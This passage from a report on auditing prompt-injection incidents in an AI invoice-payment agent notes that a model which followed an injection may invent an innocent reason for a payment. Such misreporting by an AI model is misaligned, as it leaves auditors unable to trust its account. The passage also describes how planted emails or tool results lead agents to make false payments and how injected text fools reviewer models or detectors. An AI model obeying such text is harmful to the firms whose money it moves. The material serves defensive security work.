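The decision to make a payment often comes from an earlier model call than the one that makes it. For each step in a run, Shah's method keeps everything before that step unchanged, reruns the model from that point many times, and counts how often the run still ends badly.

Suppose the false payment recurs in 40% of runs restarted when the model reads the email, 45% of those restarted when it plans the payment, and 100% of those restarted after that. Restarting at an early step also repeats every later decision, which can make the early step seem important when it isn't. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference, which here is the planning step. He validated the method only on small artificial models whose true causes he knew, and with simulated tools. A company would also need simulated tools,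 because rerunning a real payment would send the money twice.

A good place to start auditing a prompt injection is the tool result the agent read just before its behavior changed. *AgentSentry* (2026) reran agents after each tool result in AgentDojo's simulated office tasks and found that most injections took effect as soon as the agent read them.

### A strong influence can be legitimate

Some researchers use attribution to stop attacks before they do harm. CausalArmor, by Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), runs a leave-one-out test whenever an agent proposes a sensitive action. If an outside text supports the action more strongly than the user's request does, a second model removes suspected instructions from that text and the agent decides again. A small open model does the scoring to save time. In a test where the attacker could follow the conversation, CausalArmor cut the success rate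 of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

The invoice assistant is a hard case for this approach. An email with a genuine invoice would score about as high as an email with a false one, because the assistant cannot pay an invoice it has not read.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested this problem with 24 matched cases. In one, a user authorises a transfer to Alice, and the researchers move her account number from the user's request to the result of a legitimate banking tool. The transfer and the user's permission stay the same. Yet a score rebuilt from CausalArmor's published description moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases. On average, it moved further than when the researchers substituted an unauthorised action, such as paying someone else.

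They also tested AttriGuard, a defence by He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) that reruns the agent with the commands in outside text weakened and blocks any tool call the rerun doesn't repeat. In its designers' tests, it stopped every fixed attack and let through 6.6% of adaptive ones on Gemini 2.5, using about twice the tokens. In the matched cases, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Ahad and colleagues built these cases to expose the problem, so the rates don't predict how often it would occur in a real office. AttriGuard's designers also exclude tasks in which the user lets outside text fully determine a critical detail, and the clerk's request nearly does this with the account number.

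An investigator therefore has to determine which block caused the April payment and whether the company's policy allowed that block to do so. The investigator can use attribution to answer only the first question. The second depends on the labels and the policy in force in April, so the record should include those labels and that policy.

### Checks before deployment

A company can find many weaknesses before an attacker does. The first step is to list every route by which text can enter the model's context. The obvious routes are prompts, tools, memory and retrieved documents. Skills, add-ons and error messages are easier to forget, as are shared services like the one OpenAI's agents used to leave data for one another.

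Software can also use the context records to list every origin that appeared in a month of test runs and compare that list with the inventory. A block with no known origin reveals an undocumented route, although this check misses routes that the tests never used. Neelou and colleagues propose that developers also supply a "behaviour certificate", a list of the tools, files and other resources that an agent may use. Software could enforce this list while the agent runs.

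Changes to prompts and to the model need the same review as the changes to tool descriptions discussed earlier, and the company should repeat its tests before any change goes live.

Those tests should include a harmless planted instruction in each route, such as an order to add a made-up code word to the next reply. For every route, the testers can then check four things:

- whether the text reached the context
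- whether the model acted on it
- whether the software outside the model would have blocked a harmful version
- whether the log recorded where the text came from

They should also plant false facts without any instruction, such as a changed account number, and try them against an imitation bank.

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a good design for such tests. They kept a statement's wording and position the same and changed only whether its source had authority. Across 450 tasks, this changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with other evidence and 1.7% of cases where it supported that evidence. The models mostly disregarded the source's authority, but these figures don't show whether they followed the statement in both versions or ignored it in both. Testers should therefore also record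 which action the model took.

### What guidance and law require

Official advice on logging is fairly general. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output, its tool use and its API calls. He also suggests watching for failed calls, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack. If the invoice assistant proposes three payments to unknown accounts and the software blocks them all, someone should look at what the assistant was reading.

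The European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as European standard EN 304 223 in December 2025. Under the standard, organisations should review logs for signs of misuse and reassess security after every major update, according to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. He and colleagues noted in March 2026 that prompt injection had been first on OWASP's Top 10 for language models for three years.

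Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. This duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in July an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products.

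The list includes recruitment, so it would cover a system that scores CVs, like the one in David C's example. It probably doesn't cover an assistant that only pays invoices, though other rules may still apply. Dumbris (2026), in *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved*, points out that the delay did not affect DORA, which covers financial firms' digital resilience, or the cybersecurity directive NIS2.

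### Private data and unreliable reviewers

A full log of contexts contains everything the assistant has read, including bank details, confidential prices and the company's cash forecast. Anyone who steals the log gets all of these. It therefore needs the strictest label that applies to anything in it, and investigators should see only the runs they are investigating. The assistant should not be able to edit or delete entries.

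Storing only hashes doesn't fully solve the privacy problem. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, and a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in under two minutes. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this, but nobody can rerun a decision from hashes alone. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full context of every payment until the accounts have passed their audit, and to delete the contexts of routine questions after a few weeks.

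Some defences also remove evidence. After CausalArmor detects an attack, it replaces the agent's earlier reasoning with a placeholder so that the agent doesn't repeat the attacker's logic. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this can make debugging harder. The log should keep the original reasoning, even though the agent no longer sees it.

Nobody can read 10,000 contexts a month, so companies will want a model to review them. But the reviewing model reads the same emails as the assistant, including any instructions to ignore fraud. Wang, Zou and colleagues found that injected text can make a model cite the wrong passages as its sources. Asking the assistant why it made a payment is no safer, because a model that has followed an injection may invent an innocent reason.

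Dedicated detectors also perform poorly on long logs. Wang, Geng and colleagues found that DataSentinel flagged every long context as malicious, even the clean ones. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of successful attacks, depending on the attack type.

The reviewing model should therefore have no tools and return only the number of the block it suspects. Software can then correct or remove that block and rerun the decision. If the false payment is just as likely as before, the reviewer either named the wrong block or found only one of several sufficient causes. An attacker can also persuade the reviewer to report nothing, which leaves the software no block to test. To limit that risk, a person should check every payment to a new account and a random sample of the rest, whatever the reviewer reports.
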